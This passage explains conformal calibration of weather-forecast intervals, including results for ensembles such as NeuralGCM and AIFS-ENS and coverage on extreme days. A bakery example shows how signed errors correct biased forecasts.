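$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\text{miss}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\tau$ is the forecast distance in days and $\eta$ the step size. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.5°C, a miss adds 0.45°C to each end and a hit removes 0.05°C. Asch and colleagues proved that after $T$ forecasts the share of misses is within $(b+\tau\eta)/(\eta T)$ of the target, where $b$ is the range of possible values. For a place with a range of 40°C, this bound is still about eight percentage points after three years of daily five-day forecasts, so the proof promises much less than the method delivered. In the experiments they adjusted the working miss rate instead of the padding, since a step size without units suits every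 climate.

The 2021 forecasts were used only for calibration. The tests covered 2022 to 2024, with the correction recalculated from the latest year of errors. The raw ensembles mostly undercovered, but NeuralGCM's rainfall intervals overcovered at targets below 90%. The correction improved coverage in both cases. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. These must be averages over many places, since 30 forecasts for one place can only produce coverage in steps of 3.3 points. Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, adapted for rainfall and fitted to the latest 30 days, also improved calibration, but by less.

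The CRPS hardly changed, as expected, because it penalises moderate overconfidence only lightly. The spread-skill ratio generally improved. AIFS-ENS had some advantage in the comparison because its developers had tuned it on data that include 2021 to 2023.

Coverage was worse on extreme days, when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction improved coverage on these days for temperature but only marginally for rainfall, and its guarantee does not apply to them. Part of the shortfall comes from choosing the days by their outcomes. For example, in a stable climate, intervals that always run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather are perfectly calibrated at the 90% level, yet they miss every one of these extreme days.

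Like nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, the method corrects each place, variable and forecast distance separately, and restoring the links between them would forfeit the guarantee.

### Biased forecasts

Adding the same padding to both ends of an interval does not move its centre. Suppose the bakery's forecasts are too low by 18 loaves on average, and the errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation of 18. Split conformal prediction with absolute errors widens the 90% interval from plus or minus 30 loaves to plus or minus 41, which gives correct coverage. But nearly all the misses are days when sales are above the interval. A baker who stocks the number of loaves at the top of the interval, expecting to run out on 5% of days, runs out on about 10%.

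Signed errors solve this problem. With 39 calibration errors, the forecaster adds the 2nd and 38th smallest signed errors to the point forecast, which again gives 90% coverage because the new error falls between them in 36 of 40 cases. The interval moves up by about 18 loaves, and its width returns to about 60. Each end now depends on only one or two extreme errors, so it needs a larger calibration set to be stable. Asch and colleagues suggest separate corrections for the two ends as a next step. Signed errors correct a bias only if it continues into the forecast period. If the bakery's forecasts had been too low in winter and became too high in summer, the correction would move the interval in the wrong direction.
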